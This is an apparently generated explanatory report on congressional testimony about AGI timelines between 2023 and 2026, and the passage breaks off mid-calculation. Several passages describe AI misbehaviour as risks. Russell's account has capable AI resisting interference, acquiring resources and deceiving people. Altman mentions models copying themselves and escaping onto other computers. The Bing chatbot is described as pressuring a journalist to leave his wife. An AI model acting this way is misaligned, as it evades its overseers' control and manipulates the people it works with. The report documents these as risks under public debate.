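# Insider and Whistleblower Testimony to Congress on AGI Timelines, 2023–2025

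## The witnesses, the forecasts and how a congressional hearing works

Between 2023 and 2025, several people with inside knowledge of the leading artificial intelligence companies told members of the US Congress that AI as capable as a human might be only a few years away. They included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, co-founders of the AI company Anthropic; Helen Toner, who had sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI on ways to control advanced systems. Only some were whistleblowers, insiders who disclose a danger or wrongdoing that their organisation would rather keep private, since Amodei and Clark spoke for their own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, testified in September 2026, when some of the dates forecast by earlier witnesses were close.

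These witnesses used different terms for the AI they predicted, and some were more confident in their forecasts than others. Both differences matter for judging whether the witnesses were right and whether anyone in Congress believed them.

### What the witnesses were forecasting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a human across most tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, described it as AI "roughly as smart as a human" and warned that arguments over the definition often derail policy conversations. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, used the stricter definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, set a lower bar than the charter in *Testimony of Sam Altman*. He called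 AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that it generally meant a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Kokotajlo (2026) added in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that such systems would be faster and cheaper than people.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, defined it as a major advance beyond current systems and described it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is broader than the description, since a system could be a major advance on the AI of June 2025 and still fall well short of a genius.

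Saunders's and Clark's forecasts both point to 2027, but for different kinds of AI. Saunders said in September 2024 that AGI might arrive in as little as three years, which means by September 2027. Clark's window for powerful AI ends in early 2027. Suppose that by that summer a company has software that makes discoveries as good as the best scientists', but people still have to set its tasks and check its work, and it cannot do most ordinary jobs. Clark could fairly say that powerful AI had arrived, but Saunders's AGI, as the charter defines it, would not have.

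Some of the dates were for specific capabilities rather than general ability. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, forecast a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Kokotajlo's 2026 date was for the automation of AI research.

### How sure they were

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and it should be stated as the probability of arrival by a given date. A forecaster might see a 10% chance of AGI by 2027, a 50% chance by 2033 and an 80% chance by 2050. These numbers are consistent, but each would give a different impression of the forecaster if quoted alone. The witnesses rarely gave numbers, and their statements fall into four kinds.

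The weakest kind of forecast is that a technology is "possible by" a given date. Saunders called AGI within three years "plausible", and Clark wrote that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. A witness can honestly say this whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%, and so loses little credibility if the date passes and nothing arrives.

A forecast of the form "at least 10% by" a given date is more informative. Later in the same hearing, Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. That is a different event from AGI, although the two are easy to confuse. An event given a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so a single miss hardly counts against the forecast. The forecast can still justify a great deal of precaution, because nobody would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing.

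A speaker who says "more likely than not by" a given date risks losing credibility if the date passes without the event. Clark's written "could be buildable" is the weakest kind of forecast, but he told a member the same morning that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, according to the official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). A reader who saw only one of the two remarks would misjudge his confidence. Kokotajlo's personal guess of about 50% by the end of 2028 was right at the threshold for "more likely than not".

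The remaining kind is a report of what colleagues believe. Toner wrote that many people in the companies saw AGI as achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three, but that she did not know how long there was to prepare. Her claim describes opinion inside the companies in 2024, so no later event can refute it. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, had seen the written statements. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records that in his opening remarks he described one to three years as "the latest prediction" before the committee, rather than as a report of what some people in the companies believed.

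A missed date should count more against a witness who gave the event a higher probability. If one witness gives an event a 10% chance of happening by some date, a second gives it 60%, and the date passes without it, the evidence favours the first witness by 2.25 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 40%. If the event had happened, the evidence would have favoured the second witness by 6 to 1. This calculation can't be done for a witness who only said the event was "possible", because that word doesn't specify a probability.

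### What each kind of witness knows and stands to gain

Former employees have seen company behavior that outsiders have not. Saunders attached to his statement an open letter from current and former AI company staff, who wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards. But such knowledge becomes outdated, and Saunders had resigned in February 2024, seven months before he testified. As evidence of rapid progress, he cited a model that OpenAI had announced to the public a few days before the hearing. His inside experience therefore supports his claims about OpenAI's conduct more than his AGI timeline. The letter's signatories also asked companies not to punish critics through their vested financial benefits, which suggests that a departing employee can have a financial reason to stay silent. One who goes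 on to work in AI safety, however, has a professional interest in people taking the danger seriously. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, and his standing depends heavily on his forecasts.

Toner served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. She therefore knew about governance from experience, including what executives tell their board and what happens when the two disagree. Her account of insiders' timelines came from her contacts among researchers and executives as well as from her board seat. She had a reason to want the board's judgement vindicated.

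Serving executives have the freshest information and the most to gain. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, introduced OpenAI as a company that "studies, builds, and deploys" AI, and such a company benefits when legislators think its product is about to transform the world. Clark asked Congress to tighten controls on chip exports to China, to let agencies buy directly from AI developers and to approve whole families of models at once. Each request sounds more urgent if powerful AI is 18 months off. Executives do sometimes testify against their apparent interest, and those passages deserve extra weight. Amodei wrote that the safety tests he wanted might cause a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this might be necessary. (A cynic would reply that strict testing also burdens smaller rivals.)

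Outside scientists have no product to sell and no access to unreleased systems. The main example is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he told senators that he had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. He also asked for a very large increase in research spending in his own field.

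Josh Hawley of Missouri, Blumenthal's Republican counterpart on the subcommittee, welcomed the 2024 witnesses partly because they lacked the executives' financial interest. That is a good reason to expect them to be candid, but a much weaker reason to expect their forecasts to be accurate.

### How a hearing works

Witnesses testify only by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff find candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they may invite only one side. Senators of the minority party can insist on a day with witnesses they choose, although they rarely invoke the rule formally. Because witnesses are selected in this way, a panel is not a representative sample of expert opinion. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight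 of AI* (2024) lists no serving executives on its September 2024 panel, which included Toner, Saunders, a former Google scientist and a policy adviser who had worked at Meta.

People can also decline to testify. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Hawley said Altman had turned down an invitation to the September 2026 hearing. Committees can subpoena a reluctant witness, but they do so mostly in investigations.

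Witnesses before most Senate committees file a written statement at least a day ahead, so members and their aides can know a witness's forecast before the hearing opens. At the hearing, witnesses summarise the statement aloud. The Congressional Research Service guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that committees seldom limit the length of the written version. Definitions and qualifications tend to appear there.

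Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings about legislation. Blumenthal's subcommittee did so by custom in July 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*) and September 2024. The transcript of Clark's 2025 appearance before the House China committee shows no oath before the opening statements. An oath matters much more for claims of fact, such as Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI, than for forecasts, because a sincere prediction that fails is not a lie.

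Members then question the witnesses. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness, and several Senate committees have similar limits. Aides often draft the questions, so a well-informed question may reflect only the aide's knowledge. Five minutes also leaves little time for any one topic. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Clark about eating disorders, Chinese data storage, chip sales, a diary and an experiment in which an AI let a fictional man die, but not about the date Clark had just given. Members can send further questions in writing, known as questions for the record. Eleven weeks after the hearing, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, answered one from Representative Seth Moulton about norms for military AI. Such a question is modest evidence that a member's interest continued beyond the public hearing.

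### Why the host committee matters

The host committee determines who hears a forecast and what they can do about it. Judiciary deals with the courts, civil liability and privacy, so its members tend to think about AI in terms of lawsuits and legal duties. The Senate's Homeland Security committee oversees the department of that name and much of how the federal government operates. Armed Services writes the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress reliably passes and members use to pass many other measures. Intelligence oversees the spy agencies and does most of its work in private. Most Senate hearings are open, but a committee can vote to close one (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The House China committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

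Different committees can include some of the same senators. Hawley chaired the subcommittee that held the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing, and he had already heard the witnesses of 2023 and 2024 on Judiciary. The Homeland Security committee's *Nomination of Hon. Markwayne Mullin* (2026) lists both Hawley and Blumenthal among the senators present.

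The table lists the six main occasions. One was a closed Senate forum in December 2023 rather than a committee hearing, and Bengio (2023) supplied a forecast for it in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. None of the six took place before the Armed Services or Intelligence committees.

| Date | Body | Witness | Date or probability given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Altman, serving executive | A general warning of serious harm |
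| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Amodei, serving executive | Two to three years to a substantial risk of AI-enabled biological attack |
| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Bengio, outside scientist | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades |
| 6 December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum | Bengio, outside scientist | AGI in a few years to a few decades |
| 17 September 2024 | Same Judiciary subcommittee | Toner, former board member | Many insiders think 10 or 20 years, some one to three; no date of her own |
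| 17 September 2024 | Same Judiciary subcommittee | Saunders, former employee | AGI "plausible" in as little as three years; at least 10% for something catastrophically dangerous in about three |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Clark, serving executive | Powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027; in answer to a question, expected at the end of 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Kokotajlo, former employee | About 50% by the end of 2028, for automated AI research |

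### What would show that a legislator changed their mind

Attendance, alarm and praise for the witnesses are poor evidence that testimony changed a legislator's mind, because members who already worry about AI also attend, express alarm and praise witnesses. A convincing case would be a legislator who had dismissed or ignored near-term AGI on the record, said something different after the testimony, and credited a witness for the change. The legislator would also have to follow up with an action that takes effort or loses them allies, and that makes little sense unless AGI is close.

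Real cases match this only in part. In July 2023 Blumenthal said that, "based on that feedback" from earlier panels, he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media. He explicitly credited testimony, but the bill concerned liability, not timelines. Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act is on the right subject, but he announced in his opening statement in June 2025, before any witness had spoken, that he was working on it, so the spoken testimony cannot have prompted it. He mentioned during his questions that he had met Clark before, and a private conversation may have prompted the bill.

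The timing of a legislator's change in position can also mislead, because new AI products, security incidents and Chinese advances reached every member of Congress during these years, whether or not they attended a hearing. If a legislator who heard the witnesses and a colleague who did not both changed position in the same month, the testimony probably was not the reason.

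## The 2023 Senate hearings and the closed forum on extreme risk

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee had been holding hearings on AI for sixteen months when it heard Toner and Saunders in September 2024. Its members had already heard a near-term forecast about biological weapons and a forecast about human-level AI that gave a very wide range of dates. Most of them asked about other things, and the senator who took the dates most seriously treated the two forecasts as one.

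### Altman and Marcus in May 2023

Thirteen senators attended the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal opened it with a recording of a software clone of his voice reading text written by ChatGPT. Many of the questions were about elections, copyright, local news and children. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), AGI first came up in a discussion of jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of employment.

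Altman replied that he expected GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, to automate some jobs away and create better ones. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI, said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any of them.

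Marcus gave the only AGI date in that exchange. He thought AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs but said "we're not that close", and he put it at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". That sounds like a figure picked for the sake of argument, since he had just said that nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take 10 years or 100.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, came close to asking Altman when AGI might arrive. She said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Altman answered that he wanted licences for the approach to AGI, not for current models, and added, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Hirono did not ask him how long. She agreed that AGI could do major harm and asked Marcus what sort of regulator he would want.

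Altman was therefore asking for an agency to license a technology whose arrival he would not date. His proposal partly avoided the need for a date, because its rules would take effect when a capability appeared, whether in two years or in twenty. He told John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that models should have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. He told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for requiring a licence. Congress would still have to pass such rules first, and Altman gave senators little to help them judge how soon they needed to act.

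Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, got Altman and Marcus to agree that an agency should license AI developers and be able to take the licence away. With a minute left he turned to war and asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said that it could, and that "we shouldn't allow that". Graham's question was about defence, but it concerned a weapon that was already feasible in 2023. (Senators returned to Altman's assurances in September 2024.)

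### Amodei's forecast of a single capability

Five senators attended the hearing on 25 July 2023: Blumenthal, Hawley, Ossoff, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. The short-term risks were bias, privacy and misinformation; the medium-term risk was the misuse of systems that had become good at science and engineering; and the long-term risk was autonomous models that might threaten humanity. He spent his opening statement on the medium-term risk, which he said combined "imminence and severity".

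Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that the difficulty of acquiring it helps keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. It found that the models of mid-2023 could fill in some of the steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that progress, Amodei predicted that models could fill in every step within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

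This forecast concerned expertise in one corner of biology, not AGI, so a senator could learn fairly little from its outcome about when AI would match people in general. A model could fulfil it and still be unable to do most of an office worker's job. The forecast could also fail while AGI was close, for example if the hard part of making a weapon turned out to be laboratory skill and not knowledge.

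The senators had no easy way to check the evidence. Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials and that all of them found the results disquieting, but his opening statement contained no test scores. The panel's third witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, provided some outside support. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* cites an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The experiment supports the claim that models could already give out worrying information, but it doesn't show that a novice could have made anything with it.

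Amodei also sounded more confident as the afternoon went on. He first spoke of a "substantial risk", then under questioning described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end he urged Congress to have controls in place by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". A "substantial risk" might mean 20%, while "likely" normally means more than half, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose one version.

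He was vaguer about autonomous AI, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. He thought its risks were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Later he said the danger of models replicating themselves would come "some unspecified period" after the biological risks.

### Bengio's revised estimate

Bengio's new forecast was that human-level AI, which he defined as systems comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks, would arrive in a few years to a couple of decades. The near end of that range worried him most. He wrote that if human-level AI came within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need longer than that to prepare.

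Bengio gave several reasons for bringing his estimate forward. The methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary, but combining them with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced far more capability than he and many other experts expected. ChatGPT could hold a written conversation that felt human to many people, which was roughly the milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Progress had also outrun expectations many times in the previous decade. Bengio still thought current systems lacked some aspects of reasoning, but his own research led him to believe a breakthrough there could be close. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, thought the necessary ingredients were probably known already.

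When AI repeatedly advances faster than expected, forecasters have good reason to bring their dates forward, but the surprises are a poor guide to how far. That depends on how much remains to be discovered, which Bengio and Hinton disagreed about. Bengio's range reflected this uncertainty. It gave legislators a reason to begin preparing, but it couldn't tell them whether the work had to be finished by 2026 or by 2040.

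Bengio also doubted that progress would stop at the human level. Computers can take in many sources of data at once, and their programs can be copied and can run more or less indefinitely. He therefore expected systems built on the principles of human intelligence to surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

### Russell on control

Russell defined AGI more strictly than anyone else on the panel, as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". He was also the most doubtful about how the field would get there, and wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough by themselves. He said AI still needed a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning, and the ability to plan over long periods. He thought it very difficult to predict when researchers would develop these capabilities.

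Russell offered no date of his own but reported other people's estimates. Hinton had shortened his from 30–50 years or more to 5–20 years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade. Every AI researcher Russell had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than previously estimated. Eight organisations had also raised $20 billion to pursue AGI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period.

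Some of the obstacles Russell listed were later overcome. For example, he wrote that language models could not deliberate for an extended period before answering, but OpenAI released a model that did so in September 2024, about fourteen months later.

Russell mainly discussed how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. In the traditional approach to AI, designers give a machine an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing it. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also have reason to resist interference, acquire resources and deceive people, since these can help it reach almost any goal.

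Russell thought that language models made matters worse, because nobody writes down their objective. They learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell or to win a partner. A model may pick up those goals along with the words, and its makers cannot tell whether it has. He pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The episode suggests an acquired goal but doesn't prove one, since a system can imitate an obsessive lover for one conversation without having any lasting aim. Russell himself noted that a model's acquired goals need not be consistent from one user to the next.

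Russell argued that the case for solving the control problem doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and he illustrated this with a story from physics. In a September 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it was far better to prepare too early than too late.

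The story shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong about timing, but not that AGI was near. Preparing early is also an easy choice only if it has few drawbacks. Russell told the senators there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", but Amodei, on the same panel, had conceded in writing that the tests he wanted might slow AI development substantially.

None of the three witnesses thought the danger was exaggerated. All had signed a public statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Press Herald reported after the hearing that other researchers disagreed with such short timelines, and that sceptics thought hype about AI's potential could help companies sell it. The subcommittee had heard doubts about short timelines in May, when Marcus said that AGI was not close.

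### What the senators did with the dates

Blumenthal took up the forecasts more than anyone. He had read the written statements, and in his opening remarks he said that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, perhaps less. This was close to what Amodei had written, apart from the missing third year. In his second round of questions he went much further:

> Superhuman AI. I think all of you agree we're not decades away.

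Blumenthal added that "we're perhaps just a couple of years away", which no witness had said. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for people misusing AI to make weapons, Bengio's range extended to a couple of decades, and Russell had not given a date. Blumenthal then described an AI that would develop a pandemic virus "on its own" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. He had applied Amodei's misuse forecast to autonomous systems, which Amodei expected later.

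Both witnesses tried to correct this. Amodei separated the biological risks from those of autonomous models, and Bengio said there was a lot of uncertainty and it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal thanked them and moved on. His actual question had been whether countermeasures were within human reach and whether a new agency should develop them. He later brought up Anthropic's tests of its model for biological dangers, but he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, not how Amodei had got from the results to an estimate of two or three years.

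Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, compared AI with military aircraft and asked which countries were closest to the United States in the field. Russell named Britain first. He had been in China a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from there. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built inferior copies of American systems, but that China clearly intended to lead.

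Hawley twice heard dates from Amodei and then moved to another subject. He first asked about computer chips and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei replied that the frightening applications were two to three years away and truly autonomous AI "maybe not much longer", while moving chip factories to America looked likely to take five to seven years. For a senator worried about China, this was probably the most useful remark of the day, because it turned an AI forecast into a problem of industrial planning. Hawley said "Yes. Good," and asked about low-paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Later he asked each witness what Congress should do right now. Amodei gave his target of 2025 or 2026. Hawley called the answers really helpful, then raised the idea of giving Americans a property right in their personal data.

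Hawley did care about AI. He thought the true nightmare was a world in which a few corporations controlled it, and he had pressed Amodei early on about Google's stake in Anthropic. The next day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, summarized his questions as covering Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Amodei's dates could have strengthened Hawley's argument on the supply chain, but Hawley already held that view without them.

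Klobuchar asked about faked election material, telephone scams and researchers' access to social media data. When Russell said he had spent three years negotiating with one platform for such access, she replied that "we don't really have 3 years to spare on AI, it sounds like". She recognized the urgency, but in the context of transparency. Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI could imitate. The transcript records no question from Ossoff.

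### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep it they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. People harmed by AI would be able to sue, and the legal immunity that protects social media would not cover AI companies. The framework also called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and other adversaries.

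Much of the framework came out of the hearings. Altman, Marcus and Graham had agreed on licensing in May, and Amodei's first recommendation in July was to secure the supply chain. But Blumenthal had already listed licensing, independent testing and transparency in his opening statement on 25 July, before that day's witnesses spoke, and the right to sue was Hawley's priority from the start. The framework's example of a model to license was GPT-4, which was already on sale. A senator who expected AGI in 2060 could have supported every part of the framework, so it is weak evidence that Blumenthal or Hawley had accepted a short timeline.

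The subcommittee discussed legislation at another hearing on 12 September. The transcript at Tech Policy Press lists the witnesses as Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

### The closed forum of December 2023

The next day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Executives, academics, campaigners and senators met in private, and the public got the participants' written statements but no transcript. People may speak more freely in such a setting, but readers can't see who asked about a forecast and who did not, as they can in the July transcript.

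The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI attended, as did Bengio and Russell. Bengio's written statement again gave a wide range for when AGI might arrive. Unlike the July panel, the forum included prominent sceptics, among them the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado.

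Malo Bourgon, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the most alarmed position. The nonprofit had worked on controlling smarter-than-human AI since long before ChatGPT. Bourgon argued that developers would probably soon be able to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and that people would lose control of those systems if technical understanding stayed anywhere near its current level. He wanted domestic regulation, an international coalition and government oversight of the computing hardware that advanced AI depends on.

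Hodan Omaar argued the other side for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. She considered the doomsday scenarios too speculative to base policy on. Bourgon and Omaar differed over who should carry the burden of proof. If Bourgon was right, a government that waited for clear evidence of lost control would get it too late to act, whereas Omaar's view implied that his reasoning would allow burdensome restrictions against a danger nobody had shown to exist. Agreeing on a date for AGI would not settle this, since someone could expect AGI in 2027 and still think it controllable.

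According to accounts of the meeting, participants were asked for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Without a transcript, there is no official record of the question or the answers. Senators would have learned little about timelines even from a full list of answers, because a p(doom) usually has no date attached. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 calls for a different response from a 10% chance by 2100.

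### The roadmap of May 2024

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees. Much of it concerned innovation, and its best-known recommendation was at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development. It did not propose a licensing agency like the one in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

The roadmap discussed AGI in its section on national security rather than in its separate section on safeguarding against AI risks. The four senators acknowledged great uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems would reach AGI, and noted that experts disagreed about what the term meant and how to tell when AGI had been achieved. They encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI better with expert help, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on that analysis.

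The roadmap went further than the hearings. In July 2023 no senator had asked a witness to define human-level AI or estimate its probability, and the roadmap asked committees to do both. It also treated AGI as a matter of defence and intelligence, as well as of privacy and lawsuits. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees were the natural candidates for the work. But the roadmap did not say that AGI was close, and it set the committees no deadline.

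## What Helen Toner and William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024

Four months after the Senate roadmap urged committees to assess how likely AGI was, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from two former OpenAI insiders, Helen Toner and William Saunders. The hearing, on 17 September 2024, was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. In *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Senator Blumenthal's office said the hearing would explore "guardrails to protect consumers" and did not single out AGI. Toner described what people in the companies believed about AGI. Saunders gave his own estimate of when AGI might be built, and his main evidence was a contest result he described inaccurately.

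### What Toner reported

Toner was then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that she had helped found in 2019. She had worked on AI policy for eight years, part of that time in Beijing.

Toner thought the widest gap between insiders and everyone else was over AGI. She wrote that people in Washington often treated it as a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI considered it "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought they could achieve it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three years.

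Toner didn't say how many people she meant by "many" and "some", so the one-to-three-year group could have been 5% of researchers or 40%. Saunders loosely supported her by saying that a lot of people inside OpenAI talked about timescales like his own. Staff are also likely to expect AGI earlier than others do, because people who expect it soon have more reason to take a job building it. Still, expectations at OpenAI seem to have moved earlier. Altman recalled in 2025 that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

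According to Toner, insiders expected AGI because they had seen more than ten years of steady progress, with plenty of room left. The people who built ChatGPT saw it as part of that progress, though it may have looked like a one-off leap to outsiders. Toner did not treat this as proof. She wrote that there was no agreed way to measure how fast AI was approaching AGI, that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect, and that there was no neutral way to decide between them. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare, which reflected the state of the science as well as her own uncertainty.

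### Why a real possibility was enough

Toner argued that Congress could act without settling the date. Even if the shortest estimates were wrong, human-level AI in the next decade or two was a real possibility. At a minimum it would transform society, and many of the people building it thought it might escape human control. (She quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.) Existing safety methods were "bandaids", and competition meant that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work got done. Useful preparations were available, and they would also help with the harms AI was already causing. She proposed six:

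- Require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information about their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
- Fund research into how to measure AI systems and make them safe.
- Build up a profession of independent auditors, perhaps with a federal authority to license them.
- Protect whistleblowers whose concerns existing law does not cover.
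- Bring more technical experts into government, partly by simplifying federal hiring.
- Clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

This is the reasoning behind buying insurance. If the measures have few drawbacks and would be worth adopting even without AGI, a modest chance of AGI is reason enough to adopt them. The same argument can't justify measures with serious drawbacks, such as a long halt to training new models, without some idea of how likely AGI is and when it might arrive. Toner also told senators that her six steps would "in no way impede further innovation", which seems optimistic for mandatory audits.

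To partly address the possibility that AGI would come quickly, Toner also recommended that Congress prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in, fast or slowly, as systems advanced. She cited "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. Altman's licensing thresholds in 2023 had a similar design. Although such rules don't require a forecast, they depend on tests that reliably detect the capability, and Toner had just told the committee that the science of testing was extremely immature. This made her proposal to fund measurement research especially important.

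Toner also wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Asked for examples, she cited only incidents the press had reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Staff had also raised concerns that OpenAI could not fully carry out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, the day before a Google event. Confidentiality obligations limited what else she could say, so senators learned less about her time on the board than the hearing's title, "Insiders' Perspectives", might suggest.

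Toner rejected the argument that any regulation of AI would give China the lead. She said Chinese developers already faced heavy regulation, a weak economy and American limits on the chips they could buy, and were "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

### Saunders's three years and his 10%

Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control AI systems. He told senators that AGI, as OpenAI's charter used the term, meant systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most jobs people can do. He thought it "plausible" that a company could build one "in as little as three years".

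Saunders wrote that companies were making rapid progress, gave one example, and acknowledged that there were "still significant gaps to close". He did not say what these gaps were or why three years might be enough to close them.

Saunders was more precise at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said he saw "at least a 10% chance" of something potentially "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. He added that "it's probably going to be longer", perhaps five years or ten, but "the stuff is coming down the road".

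Saunders's 10% was the chance of a system able to cause a catastrophe, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. He introduced the estimate with "when I thought about this" and linked it to his decision to leave OpenAI, so the three years may run from his resignation in February 2024 rather than from the hearing. Because he thought a longer wait was more likely, his probability for three years must have been between 10% and 50%.

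Some arithmetic shows how much later than three years the most likely dates could be. Suppose that the chance of such a system arriving is the same every year, and call it *p*. A 10% chance over three years means a 90% chance of getting through all three without it:

(1 − *p*)³ = 0.9, so *p* ≈ 3.5% a year.

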